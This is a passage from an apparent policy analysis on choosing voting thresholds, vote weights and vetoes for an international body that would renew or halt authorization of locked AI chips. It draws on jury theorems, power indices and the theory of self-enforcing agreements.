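This is a reason to have more than a few members, but it doesn't show that a majority is the right threshold. The theorem assumes majority rule and treats a false halt and a missed halt as equally bad.

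### From evidence to a threshold

Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the best voting rule when members have the same goal but different abilities. If the two options are equally likely to be correct beforehand and members' errors are independent, each vote should have a weight of ln(p/(1 − p)), the natural logarithm of that member's odds of being right. A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20 and one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, so one 90% member should outvote two 70% members. A member who is right half the time gets zero. When all members are equally able, their weights are equal, so the best rule is simple majority.

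But danger and safety are seldom equally likely, and the two errors are seldom equally harmful. In *Are qualified majority rules special?*, Nitzan and Paroush (1984) showed that a supermajority can be the best rule when there is a prior bias toward the status quo, and that the size of that supermajority depends on the strength of the bias and on the members' number and ability. In *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997) derived a general rule that also allows for errors of unequal harm and for members who recognize danger better than safety, or the reverse.

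For equally able, independent members, the rule takes only a few steps to derive. Let h of the n members vote to halt. A member who is right with probability p is p/(1 − p) times as likely to vote to halt when continuing is dangerous as when it is safe. Each vote to halt therefore multiplies the odds of danger by p/(1 − p), and each vote to continue divides them by the same amount. There are h votes of the first kind and n − h of the second, which leaves a net h − (n − h) = 2h − n multiplications:

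odds of danger after the vote = prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(2h − n)

Let F be the cost of a false halt and M the cost of a missed halt. Halting is the better choice when the probability of danger times M exceeds the probability of safety times F, or in other words when the odds of danger exceed F/M. The body should therefore halt when

prior odds × (p/(1 − p))^(2h − n) > F/M.

If fifteen members are each right 70% of the time, and the probability before the vote that continuing is dangerous is 5%, the prior odds of danger are 1 to 19. Each vote to halt multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each vote to continue divides them by the same factor. If halting wrongly and continuing wrongly are equally bad, halting is the better choice when (7/3)^(2h − 15) exceeds 19, where h is the number of votes to halt. Nine votes give (7/3)³, or 12.7, and ten give (7/3)⁵, or 69.2. The probability of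 danger is 40% after nine votes and 78% after ten, so ten is the best threshold. The other rows of the table are calculated the same way.

| How many times worse a missed halt is | Votes that should cause a halt | Same rule as a vote to renew | Chance of a false halt when continuing is safe | Chance of a missed halt when continuing is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equally bad) | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 0.4% | 27.8% |
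| 10 | 8 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 6 of 15 | 10 of 15 | 27.8% | 0.4% |

The best threshold depends only weakly on how bad a missed halt is relative to a false one. Making a missed halt ten times worse lowers the best threshold by about 1.4 votes on average. Eight votes is best when a missed halt is 8 to 44 times as bad as a false one, and seven is best when it is 44 to 241 times as bad. Two founders whose estimates of this ratio differ fivefold could therefore still agree on the rule.

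In this example, the familiar rule of requiring two thirds for a halt makes sense only if a missed halt is at most 1.5 times as bad as a false one. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe should want a rule closer to requiring two thirds for renewal, which is best when a missed halt is between 241 and about 1,300 times as bad as a false one.

If a missed halt is more than about 6.3 million times as bad as a false one, the chips should stop even when all fifteen members vote to continue. Founders who treat human extinction as infinitely bad would therefore have no use for a vote, unless they think a halt also carries some risk of extinction.

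#### How much depends on the assumptions

A prior of 5% might suit a meeting called after an alarming incident. At a routine renewal the chance of danger could be far lower. If it were one in a thousand and a missed halt were 1,000 times worse, the two figures would almost exactly cancel and eight votes would be the best threshold. (Frequent votes also give errors more chances to accumulate, which a single-vote calculation leaves out.)

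The members' ability matters just as much. The four thresholds in the table become 12, 9, 6 and 3 if each member is right only 60% of the time, and 9, 8, 8 and 7 if each is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is therefore a good rule for very able members almost regardless of the costs, because their votes outweigh the other factors. With weak members, the best threshold depends almost entirely on the prior and the costs. Nobody knows how often a government would correctly recognize a dangerous AI system, so the choice of 70% is a guess.

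Members may also be better at recognizing safety than danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a problem of "incredible truths", in which a very specific claim is hard to recognize even when it is true. "This system is about to escape human control" is much more specific than "nothing terrible will happen this week". Suppose each member votes to halt 40% of the time when continuing is dangerous and 5% of the time when it is safe. A vote to halt then multiplies the odds of danger by eight (0.40/0.05), while a vote to continue only reduces them to 63% of what they were (0.60/0.95).

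In this case four votes out of fifteen justify a halt, even if the two errors are equally bad and the prior probability of danger is still 5%. A four-vote threshold would miss 9% of real dangers, while a simple majority would miss 79%. The four-vote threshold would also cause a false halt in about 0.5% of votes where there is no danger. So if members rarely raise false alarms but often miss real dangers, the threshold for halting should be well below half. This is the strongest theoretical case for letting a minority stop the chips. It depends on members' error rates, which founders could partly test by giving members exercises with known answers.

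### When members share the same evidence

Fifteen governments would not judge independently, because many would read the same safety tests, perhaps all from the company that built the system, and consult the same few experts. A secret ballot doesn't solve this, because one bad report can mislead members who have never spoken to each other.

Suppose the shared evidence is misleading one time in ten. Each member votes correctly with probability 0.75 when the evidence is good and 0.25 when it is misleading. Each member is still right 70% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), but a majority of fifteen is right only 88.6% of the time instead of 95%. Adding members can raise this figure to at most 90%. In the version of the jury theorem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers most defensible, a very large group is only as reliable as the facts it relies on.

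The thresholds change more drastically. Even a unanimous vote can now multiply the odds of danger by at most nine, because there is always a one-in-ten chance that the evidence has misled everyone together. Starting from a 5% prior, fifteen votes to halt raise the probability of danger to just 32%. If the two errors are equally bad, no vote could justify a halt. If a missed halt is 1,000 times worse, the chips should stop even if all fifteen members vote to continue. If it is 10 or 100 times worse, the best thresholds remain eight and seven votes, respectively.

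Only the results in the middle rows of the table therefore hold under a moderate amount of shared error. The table does not show that the threshold should be exactly six votes or ten. Once members depend on one source of evidence, adding a second independent source helps more than adding ten members.

Copying has a similar effect. Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, proved that if a group uses the best rule and its members' abilities stay the same, no pattern of members following one another can beat independent voting. Members who always follow others should have no weight. If ten of the fifteen governments copy the other five, only those five votes should count toward the threshold.

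Groups that cannot choose their rule are an exception. Suppose a body of three must decide by simple majority, and one member is right 95% of the time while the other two are right 70% of the time. If they vote independently, the majority is right 88.9% of the time. If the weaker two copy the strongest, it is right 95% of the time. A one-member-one-vote body might therefore decide better if small governments defer to one with an outstanding AI safety institute, though no better than that institute would alone.

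Nitzan and Paroush favor secret ballots because secrecy protects independence. Their theorem leaves out what members learn from discussion, which usually improves their individual judgments but also makes those judgments more alike. A sensible procedure might be to share all the evidence and then vote in secret. But if each member signs with its own key, its signature reveals its vote, so the secret ballot would have to come before the signing.

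### Why unanimity can distort votes

Members who share a goal can still have a reason to vote against their own evidence. Suppose all fifteen members must sign to renew an authorization, and one has a worrying test result. Its refusal matters only if the other fourteen all sign. But if they all sign because their own tests look fine, fourteen reassuring results outweigh one worrying result, and the member may conclude that it should sign too. If everyone reasons this way, the body could renew the authorization even though several members have evidence of danger.

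The political economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer analyzed this problem for criminal juries in 1998. They looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no juror can do better by changing only their own vote. In their model, jurors who must be unanimous to convict sometimes vote to convict even when their own evidence points to innocence. As the jury grows, the chance of a wrong verdict approaches zero under every rule that requires a fixed fraction of votes, except unanimity. A jury that must be unanimous to convict can even convict innocent defendants more often than one that decides by majority.

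The same calculation applies to the chips. Suppose all fifteen members in the table must agree to renew, and a missed halt is 100 times worse than a false one. If everyone votes honestly, 99.5% of safe votes end in a false halt, because at least one member almost always has a misleading result. In the strategic equilibrium, a member with a worrying result signs the renewal anyway about 63% of the time. This reduces false halts to 82.5% of safe votes but raises the chance of missing a real danger from almost nothing to 1.2%. A seven-vote threshold does far better, with false halts in 13.1% of safe votes and a 1.5% chance of missing a real danger.

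Buterin's three-of-three rule, which lets any one signer halt the chips, is the best rule for three equally able bodies with the same prior if a missed halt is between 44 and 241 times as bad as a false one. Honest voting is then also an equilibrium. This makes the rule easier to defend than unanimity among fifteen, which would be best only if a missed halt were more than a million times as bad as a false one. Even so, 66% of votes held when it is safe to keep the chips running would end in a false halt, because three signers this fallible provide little evidence.

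#### The case for unanimous juries

Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, replied that real juries differ from this model in two ways: failure to agree usually leads to a mistrial, and jurors talk before they vote. With mistrials, a single juror can be decisive either when all the others want to convict or when all the others want to acquit, so being decisive is no longer a sign that everyone else saw evidence of guilt. With communication, jurors can take a straw poll, pool what they know and vote on the result. Coughlan found conditions under which honest voting is an equilibrium in each case, and showed that the unanimity rule then produces better verdicts than any other.

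Chip authorization has no equivalent of a mistrial, but founders could create one, for example by letting the chips run at reduced speed for two weeks when members cannot agree on whether to continue or halt. A straw poll would be simpler to arrange, but it works only if members have similar standards, because a government that would halt at a 1% risk has a reason to exaggerate its evidence to one that would wait for 50%. Chen (2002) reported in *Judging the Jury Vote* that Feddersen doubted that unanimity encourages frank discussion as much as people had thought.

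Voters may also be less strategic than the model assumes, or may prefer to vote honestly. This preference matters most in large electorates, where one vote almost never decides the outcome. In the fifteen-member body with a threshold of seven, a single vote decides about one safe case in eight, so members would have more reason to vote strategically. Setting the threshold at the number of votes the formula gives is a better protection, because members who share the formula's assumptions then gain nothing by misreporting their evidence.

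### A majority with a veto

Under unanimity, a member who doubts a proposal can object only by blocking it. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe proposed letting each member vote yes, vote no or cast a veto. A change passes if a majority favors it and nobody vetoes it. In their model, members want a reform only if it would leave no one worse off. They can disagree because they have different information or because the reform would harm someone.

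Under majority rule with a veto, a member with mildly unfavorable information can vote no without blocking the decision, so the vote pools everyone's evidence. A member who would be seriously harmed can use the veto. Under unanimity, a member with only weak evidence against the decision must either block it or hide its doubts. Simple majority rule also pools the evidence but doesn't protect a member who would be seriously harmed.

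The economists Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe think NATO, the Council of the European Union and the South American trade bloc Mercosur should consider replacing unanimity, where they still require it, with a veto rule, according to Mapping Ignorance's *Majority with veto rule versus unanimity* (2018). In a World Economic Forum article (2015), they call the idea "unanimity with constructive abstention", which diplomats may find easier to accept. Members who oppose a proposal but don't want to veto it would abstain. The economists' laboratory experiments, reported in *Unanimous Rules in the Laboratory* (2016), also favored the veto rule.

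The effect of a veto depends on whether members can use it against renewal or against a halt. A veto over renewal lets a member convinced of grave danger stop the chips alone, while a member with a slightly worrying test result can vote no without using the veto. This suits founders who mainly fear failing to halt when necessary. A veto over halts suits founders who mainly fear halting unnecessarily, because a government whose hospitals or army would suffer can keep the chips running.

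Since a chip cannot distinguish a no vote from a veto, members would have to vote first, count the vetoes, and then all sign if the renewal passed. Members must also use the veto sparingly, because the rule turns back into unanimity if they veto whenever they feel fairly sure of themselves.

### The most alarmed and the least alarmed

That danger is called the unilateralist's curse. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any one member can take an action that affects everyone. In one example, twenty nations can each cool the planet by spraying sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one decides that the benefits outweigh the costs, and the temperature drops. None of the nations is selfish. The spraying happens because the nation with the most favorable estimate of its effects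 decides for all twenty.

The idea comes from auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to be the one who overestimated the prize most. Armstrong (2016) points out in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner may have paid too much by every other bidder's estimate.

In Bostrom and colleagues' model, the action has a true value V, and each of N members sees V plus a random error. Each acts if its own estimate is positive. If V is negative, the chance that at least one member acts by mistake is

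1 − F(−V)^N,

where F(x) here is the probability that an error is below x. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One member alone would act wrongly 16% of the time. With four members the chance that someone does is about 50%, and with fifteen it is 93%. If the fifteen took a majority vote, it would be about one in 1,100.

The curse works in reverse when something requires everyone's cooperation and any one member can block it. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the Norse god Baldr, who must stay in the underworld because one giantess refuses to weep for him. Their other examples include the Security Council veto and a committee that lacks a quorum if one person stays away.

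A voting rule can make it too easy or too hard to halt the chips. If any member can cause a halt, as under a unanimous renewal rule, the most alarmed member decides. With fifteen honest members who are each right 70% of the time, at least one will want to halt in 99.5% of safe votes. The least alarmed member decides if any member can keep the chips running, as with Aarne and Petrie's operating licenses, and the same body would then miss 99.5% of real dangers. In general, if a halt needs h votes, the h-th most alarmed member decides. With a threshold near the middle, that member has a moderate view and is less likely to be extremely wrong.

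Members can also correct for the curse themselves. In one version of the model, with two members, each should act only if its estimate is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four members, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. A simpler norm is for a member to act alone only if it believes a majority would agree. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this approach as "comply in action, defy in thought." But a government that followed this norm would seldom use a veto against the majority, which would defeat the purpose of giving it a veto.

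Critics can point to cases where acting alone did good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes Bostrom and colleagues' admission that history doesn't clearly favor conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes of acting alone better than the failures, and that people in the past may have deferred too much to authority for other reasons.

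A halt called by one member also differs from one actor's release of sulfate or secrets, because the body can usually end the halt. This is a good reason to favor halting, but the formula already accounts for it when weighing false halts against missed ones. Even when a missed halt is 100 times worse than a false one, the best threshold for the fifteen members in the table is seven votes, well above one.

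### Votes cast out of interest

One objection is that governments would not vote only on what they believe about danger. A government with a large AI industry may vote to continue regardless of the test results, and one that is falling behind may welcome any halt. Governments may also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether it is worth taking, in which case the vote has no single correct answer.

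Some versions of the jury theorem allow for self-interest. If each member can judge reasonably accurately which option is better for itself, a majority vote tends to find the option that is better for most members. But a majority vote ignores how much each member has at stake, so eight governments that would gain a little from continuing can outvote seven that might lose everything.

The ranking result doesn't depend on members' motives. If any one member can halt the chips, the member most willing to halt decides, whether that willingness comes from fear, rivalry or a wish to bargain. Self-interest widens the gap between the members most and least willing to halt, which strengthens the case against letting any one of many members decide alone.

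A weaker form of the formula still holds when some members would vote the same way whatever the evidence. Their votes carry no information, so the body should work out the threshold from the other members' votes, then add one for each member certain to vote to halt. Suppose a missed halt is 100 times worse than a needless one. If four of the fifteen members would never vote to halt, only eleven votes are informative, and the best threshold falls from seven to five. If the four would always vote to halt, it rises to nine, which is their four votes plus five informative ones. Every two votes that are certain in advance move the best threshold by one. Founders would find this hard to apply, because no government would admit that its vote was certain in advance.

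The same arithmetic applies when members are absent for reasons unrelated to danger. If four of the fifteen are missing, five of the remaining eleven should be able to halt the chips. But a default-continue rule that was right for fifteen still requires seven votes to halt, while the matching default-lapse rule still requires nine to renew, so three refusals are enough for a halt. A body could correct for this by adjusting its threshold to attendance, but a chip that checks for a fixed number of signatures could not.

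## Theory: voting weights, vetoes and whether members would comply

Governments that vote according to their interests are bargaining with one another. The voting threshold determines how often a member must accept a decision that hurts it and how much the others must offer for its consent.

### The cost of being outvoted and the cost of agreeing

The standard account of this bargain comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they imagine someone choosing a voting rule before knowing which issues will come up. The harm this person expects from decisions that go against them falls as the threshold rises, and it disappears under unanimity because nobody has to accept a decision they oppose. But a higher threshold also means that reaching agreement takes more time and effort. The best threshold minimizes the sum of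 the expected harm and the time and effort spent reaching agreement.

Agreement gets steeply harder to reach as the required vote nears unanimity. If eight of fifteen votes are enough, the others can replace a member that asks too much for its vote. If all fifteen are necessary, no member can be replaced, so each can gain by holding out. In assessing this difficulty, Buchanan and Tullock also count the bargains that people never manage to reach. Under a weekly renewal, members could reopen this bargaining every week.

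*The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the same book, notes that a dictator would be the best rule if only the time and effort of reaching agreement mattered. This helps explain why the treaty drafts let a director-general act alone in an emergency. Their thirty-day limit reflects the harm a decision can do to members who did not agree to it.

Members can prefer different voting thresholds, as an invented example shows. Suppose a halt needs k of 15 votes, and each member loses k²/2 units to bargaining. One member also expects to lose 10 units for each vote that k falls below 15. Its total loss is 10(15 − k) + k²/2, which is smallest when k is 10. If it expected to lose only 4 units per vote, perhaps because it had little AI industry, its best threshold would be 4. At 15 units per vote, it would want unanimity.

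A halt would affect countries very unequally, even under a rule like Buterin's that treats every chip alike. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Buchanan and Tullock describe a similar problem among oil drillers in *The Rule of Unanimity*. An owner with better equipment than most may want a collective limit on drilling, but if a simple majority sets the quotas, he has to worry about what the others will allow him, and only a rule that requires his consent removes that worry completely.

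Buchanan and Tullock expect people to insist on near-unanimity for any collective decision that could take away their property, or else to prefer no collective decision at all. In their example, a zoning board may need near-consensus among the neighbors before it changes how an owner can use land. By the same reasoning, the United States might prefer no authorizing body to one in which eight of fifteen governments could shut down its data centers.

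Buchanan and Tullock's argument for a compromise threshold works only if members can't predict which side they will be on. They admit that it has little relevance where people can foresee permanent coalitions and one coalition starts with a clear advantage. Computing power divides countries this way, since everyone already knows who has the data centers. Governments are less sure whose laboratory will cause the first serious alarm, and that might make them a little more willing to accept a general rule. It probably isn't enough to make the United States indifferent between a threshold of eight and a veto.

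### Weight and power

A member's share of the votes is a poor guide to its influence, so giving the United States more votes may not be an easy way to win its consent. The Banzhaf index measures influence by counting how often a member's vote decides the result. The British scientist Lionel Penrose devised the underlying measure in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf rediscovered it in 1965.

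To calculate the index, one lists every combination of yes and no votes that passes a decision. A member is decisive in a combination if changing its yes to a no would defeat the decision. Its index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the sum of those numbers for all members. The sociologist James Coleman added a measure of the whole body, the power to act, which is the fraction of all possible combinations that pass a decision.

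In a council of four members, A, B, C and D, with 50, 20, 15 and 15 votes, there are sixteen possible combinations of yes and no votes. At a threshold of 51, a decision passes if A and at least one other member vote yes, which happens in seven of the sixteen. A is decisive in all seven, while each of the others is decisive only when it is the only member voting yes with A. Measured by share of decisive votes, A has 70% of the power and the others have 10% each, even though B has a third more votes than C or D.

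At a threshold of 67, A needs either B or both C and D to pass a motion. Five combinations pass, and the counts become 5, 3, 1 and 1 for A, B, C and D. The table gives the results for other thresholds.

| Threshold | A (50 votes) | B (20) | C (15) | D (15) | Combinations that pass | Members with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 7 of 16 | A |
| 67 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 5 of 16 | A |
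| 75 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 4 of 16 | A |
| 85 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 3 of 16 | A and B |
| 86 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 1 of 16 | All four |

Higher thresholds give more members a veto. Raising the threshold from 85 to 86 votes gives C and D a veto and makes all four members equal. But a higher threshold doesn't always help a middle-sized member. As the threshold rises, B's share goes from 10% to 30%, then to 20%, 37.5% and finally 25%. Negotiators would need to calculate these shares before agreeing to a threshold, because small changes to it matter and the direction of their effect is hard to guess.

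The power to act, which is the share of possible yes/no vote combinations that pass a motion, falls from 44% at a threshold of 51 to 6% at 86. At 86, 94% of combinations halt the chips if the vote is to renew authorization, but only 6% do if the vote is to stop them. The calculation treats yes and no as equally likely for every member. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices to Inform the Choice of Voting*, explains that it describes what the rules allow and does not predict how anyone will vote. A routine renewal that everybody supports will pass at any threshold.

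Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, found that the UN Security Council's voting rules had nearly immobilized it from the start, and that enlarging the council made this worse. The original council had eleven members and needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members. Under that rule, only 57 of the 2,048 possible combinations of yes and no votes (2.8%) pass a measure. With fifteen members and nine votes required, the figure is 2.6%.

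Coleman also separated a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it. In the invented council, A can prevent any decision at every threshold in the table. Its power to initiate is the fraction of failing combinations of votes that would pass if A switched to yes. That fraction is 78% at a threshold of 51, 23% at 85 and 7% at 86.

John Maynard Keynes saw the same problem in 1943, when the United States wanted important decisions at the planned International Monetary Fund (IMF) to require four fifths of the votes. Leech quotes his warning that this would limit American power to make changes as much as it increased American power to stop them. Likewise, a government that demands a very high threshold for renewal, so that it can always stop the world's chips, makes it easier for other governments to stop its own chips.

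### Votes by population, money or compute

Weighting votes by population appeals to people who think a citizen of any country should have the same influence. Simple proportionality doesn't achieve this, according to Penrose. Suppose N people in a country vote independently, and each is equally likely to vote yes or no. The chance that one vote decides the national result is about

√(2/(πN)).

A citizen's chance of casting the decisive vote is about 1 in 1,250 in a country with a million voters and 1 in 12,500 in a country with a hundred million. The larger country has a hundred times as many voters, but it needs only ten times the power of the smaller one to give citizens of both countries the same influence over the council. *Equal Representation in Two-tier Voting Systems* (Maaser and Napel, 2007) gives the general rule that a country's power should be proportional to the square root of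 its population. China has about four times as many people as the United States, so it would get about twice the power.

Square-root weights produce square-root power only with a suitable threshold, as the table above suggests. Życzkowski (2018) analyzes such a system for the Council of the European Union. In 2004, when the EU had twenty-five members, a group of voting theorists supported a threshold of 62%.

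Penrose's rule assumes that citizens vote independently and that their government follows the majority. If people in the same country tend to agree, the case for square-root weights weakens, and the right weights are closer to proportional to population. The rule is of very little use where citizens can't vote their government out, and even in democracies, chip authorization would decide few elections.

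Votes could instead be based on financial contributions, as they largely are at the IMF and were at Intelsat. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's economic output and China about a sixth. If votes matched those shares, each country could veto a decision that needed 85% of the vote. If decisions needed two thirds, neither could block one alone, but the two together could. Both countries might accept this formula, and it would help fund the body, but it would give poor countries little say over a risk they share.

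Weighting votes by computing power gives a more extreme result. With 72% of the weight, the United States alone could pass or block any decision that needs a two-thirds majority. The other members together, with 28%, could do neither. China would gain a veto only if the threshold were above 90%.

Members would also argue about how to measure compute. 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because it relies on weaker chips. Counting by owner instead of location, Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies held just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Depending on the measure, China would gain a veto once the approval threshold rose above about 82%, 90% or 95%.

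Smuggled chips could account for much of the difference. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. One attraction of the formula is that the Chinese government would have to declare these chips to claim votes for them. A serious drawback is that it rewards members for buying more chips, an odd incentive for a body that may have to stop them. Founders could freeze the weights on the day the body starts, but the numbers would soon be out of date. The American share of newly acquired compute had already risen to 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 reports.

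The best argument for weighting votes by compute is that the countries with the most chips lose the most from a false halt and can do the most damage by leaving the agreement. But a missed halt could harm people everywhere, including in countries with no data centers.

### Requiring two majorities

A double majority avoids having to choose one formula. A decision passes only if it wins a majority in each of two groups of members, or in each of two ways of counting the same votes. The draft EU constitution of 2003 would have required thirteen of twenty-five states, representing at least 60% of the population. It failed at the Brussels summit that December because Poland and Spain objected.

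For chip authorization, the United States and China could form one group and thirteen other governments the other, with decisions requiring a majority in each group, meaning both large countries and at least seven of the others. If this rule applies to renewing authorization, either large country can halt the chips by withholding approval, and so can any seven of the thirteen. If it applies to halting the chips, both large countries and seven of the others must agree to a halt. The power to act is one in eight in either case (1/4 × 1/2), compared with one in two for a simple majority of fifteen.

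A chip could enforce the rule by storing one public key for each group and requiring both signatures. If chips accepted either signature instead, they would stop only if both groups withheld approval, which would take at least one of the two large countries and seven of the thirteen others. This seems a more balanced rule for a halt, because neither large country could cause one alone and the smaller countries would need at least one large country to agree.

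The design works best when the groups represent interests that founders want to protect separately. It also makes group membership valuable. A government that expected to become a large AI producer would want to be in the same group as the United States and China, where it would have a much larger share of the vote.

### When losers can refuse to obey

The calculations so far assume that governments obey the result. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (2003 working paper, final version 2006), Maggi and Morelli ask which voting rule would survive if nobody could force the losers to comply.

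In their model, N governments vote on a joint action that works only if all of them take part. If it works, each gains a benefit B. Taking part costs a government either a low amount L, which is less than B, or a high amount H, which is more. Each government knows only its own cost, and before an issue comes up none knows which cost it will have. If s governments have the low cost, the action is worthwhile for the group when the total benefit, N × B, is at least the total cost, s × L + (N − s) × H. Rearranging gives

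s ≥ N × (H − B)/(H − L).

If an outside authority can enforce the result, the best threshold is this number rounded up. Suppose that each of fifteen governments gains 10 units from a joint halt and loses either 4 or 16. Then s must be at least 15 × 6/12, or 7.5, so a simple majority of eight is best.

Without enforcement, a high-cost government that loses the vote can keep its chips running. It saves 16 units and loses 10 because the halt fails, for a gain of 6. But the members then stop cooperating for good. The government obeys only if

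H − B ≤ U × δ/(1 − δ),

where U is the average benefit it expects from each future vote, and δ measures how much it values the next vote compared with the present one. If each government is equally likely to have a high or low cost, U is about 0.63 in this example. The condition holds only if δ is at least 0.905, meaning that governments care about the next vote at least 90.5% as much as about this one.

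If they care less than that, the best rule that members will obey is unanimity, because it never requires a government to act against its interest. A supermajority short of unanimity does not help, because a government outvoted twelve to three gains as much from cheating as one outvoted eight to seven.

The value of δ depends on how stable governments are and how often they vote. A weekly vote would not necessarily make compliance easier, because most renewals would require no sacrifice from anyone. A loser has a reason to comply only if it expects to benefit soon from others' cooperation in a vote that does require sacrifice, and serious proposals for a halt might be years apart.

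Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to have the same preferences, because cooperation is then worth more to them. It is also easier to sustain for technical questions than for sensitive ones, so an organization may do best to require unanimity only for the sensitive ones. Payments from winners to losers can also help, although a winner may refuse to pay and a supporter may vote no hoping for compensation. An organization may start with unanimity and move to majority rule as it grows, but in their model it never moves back.

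Their results are discouraging for a global halt by majority vote, because a halt would be about as sensitive as any question between governments. They also suspect, but do not prove, that powerful members should have vetoes when weaker ones do not, since a powerful member has less to lose if the organization collapses. This conjecture supports the vetoes that the later treaty draft gives the United States and China.

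A halt on AI might be harder to sustain than their model suggests, because they assume that one defector destroys the benefit for everyone. If a government secretly runs a small cluster during a halt, it may still enjoy most of the safety that the halt provides. It then saves the full 16 units and gives up nothing. The required δ rises from 0.905 to 0.962, and even a government that voted for the halt can save 4 units by cheating. A government might also hope that a few months of computing alone would give it a permanent lead over its rivals, and then the threat of losing their cooperation later would do little to deter it.

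### What a lock in the chip changes

Locked chips would supply some of the enforcement that international organizations usually lack. If a government's chips stop when authorization expires, the government cannot ignore a failed renewal vote, so a threshold below unanimity becomes workable. A member that votes against renewal and loses can switch off its own chips, but it has no peaceful way to stop everyone else's.

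Most countries would find it very hard to escape the lock by making their own chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). China is the main exception, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

If a government can keep only a tenth of its chips outside the lock, and its gain from cheating shrinks in proportion, from 16 units to 1.6, the required δ falls from 0.962 to 0.718. Even an imperfect lock could therefore make majority rule much easier to sustain.

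The advantage of having unlocked chips might not shrink in proportion to their number. Once all other chips have stopped, even a small number of unlocked ones could form the most powerful AI cluster in the world. Huawei's production is small compared with Nvidia's, but it would matter much more during a halt that stopped every Nvidia chip. Members would need another way to monitor unlocked chips, or a rule that kept enough locked chips running to remove the advantage.

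The US government is best placed to obtain the kind of secret bypass that Aarne and Petrie worry about, because American companies design most of the leading chips. China would have reason to suspect that the United States had one even if it did not. The lock thus works best on countries that import all their chips, and most of these have too little compute to undermine a halt anyway. Compliance by the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, would still depend largely on what each expected to lose if the agreement broke down.

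Chip locks could make the punishment for cheating more precise. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender, since this hurts the remaining members much less than ending all cooperation. An authorizing body could do this by leaving the offender's chips out of the next renewal, but only if authorizations apply to specific chips. Buterin's proposed signatures authorize either all chips or none, which prevents the body from favoring some members but also rules out this punishment.

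### The democratic objection to supermajorities

Even if members would obey a supermajority rule, it might be unfair. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority is the only rule for choosing between two options that always gives a result (a tie counts) and meets three conditions. The result must not depend on who casts which vote. If every voter switches sides, the result must switch too. And if an option ties or wins, and one voter then moves toward it, it must win outright.

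The proof starts with equal votes. The first two conditions then require a tie, because swapping the two options and then swapping the two groups of voters restores the original votes. One more vote for either side must break the tie, and further votes for that side can't undo its victory, so the side with more votes always wins.

A supermajority rule does not treat the options alike. If a halt needs ten of fifteen votes, six members voting to continue can defeat nine voting to stop. In *Counting the Many* (2013), the political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues that such rules fail to respect people's judgments equally because they give more weight to those who prefer the status quo. She also thinks they often protect minorities that are already powerful. Delays and further deliberation could make a majority more careful without letting a minority win.

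Defenders reply that a majority may care only a little about a decision that would ruin the minority. Buchanan and Tullock go further and see nothing special about 51%. They argue that a person deciding how to be governed should weigh the likely harm from each rule, which for some decisions means requiring nearly everyone's consent.

A high threshold helps whichever minority prefers the default, so it is an imprecise way to protect any particular group. Under default-continue, where computing continues unless members vote to halt it, a high threshold protects countries that want to keep their data centers running, including the world's two most powerful, but not a small country that fears a catastrophe. Founders who want to protect particular users, such as hospitals, could do so more directly with a baseline ruleset.

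May's theorem also gives weaker support to simple majority among governments than among citizens. The 97 least populous members of the United Nations are a majority of its 193 states but contain less than a tenth of the world's people. If the aim is to treat people equally, giving each government one vote can be as unfair as any supermajority rule. Requiring a majority of both states and population would come closer to that aim, though, like a supermajority rule, it favors the default outcome.

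Voters can also respect one another as equals and still treat the options unequally when one mistake is much worse than the other. They can agree, for example, to stop a dangerous machine more readily than they start it. A simple majority could adopt such a rule and keep the right to change it. That would meet much of Schwartzberg's objection, but the rule would then last only as long as a majority wanted it.

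## Theory: different thresholds for stopping and resuming

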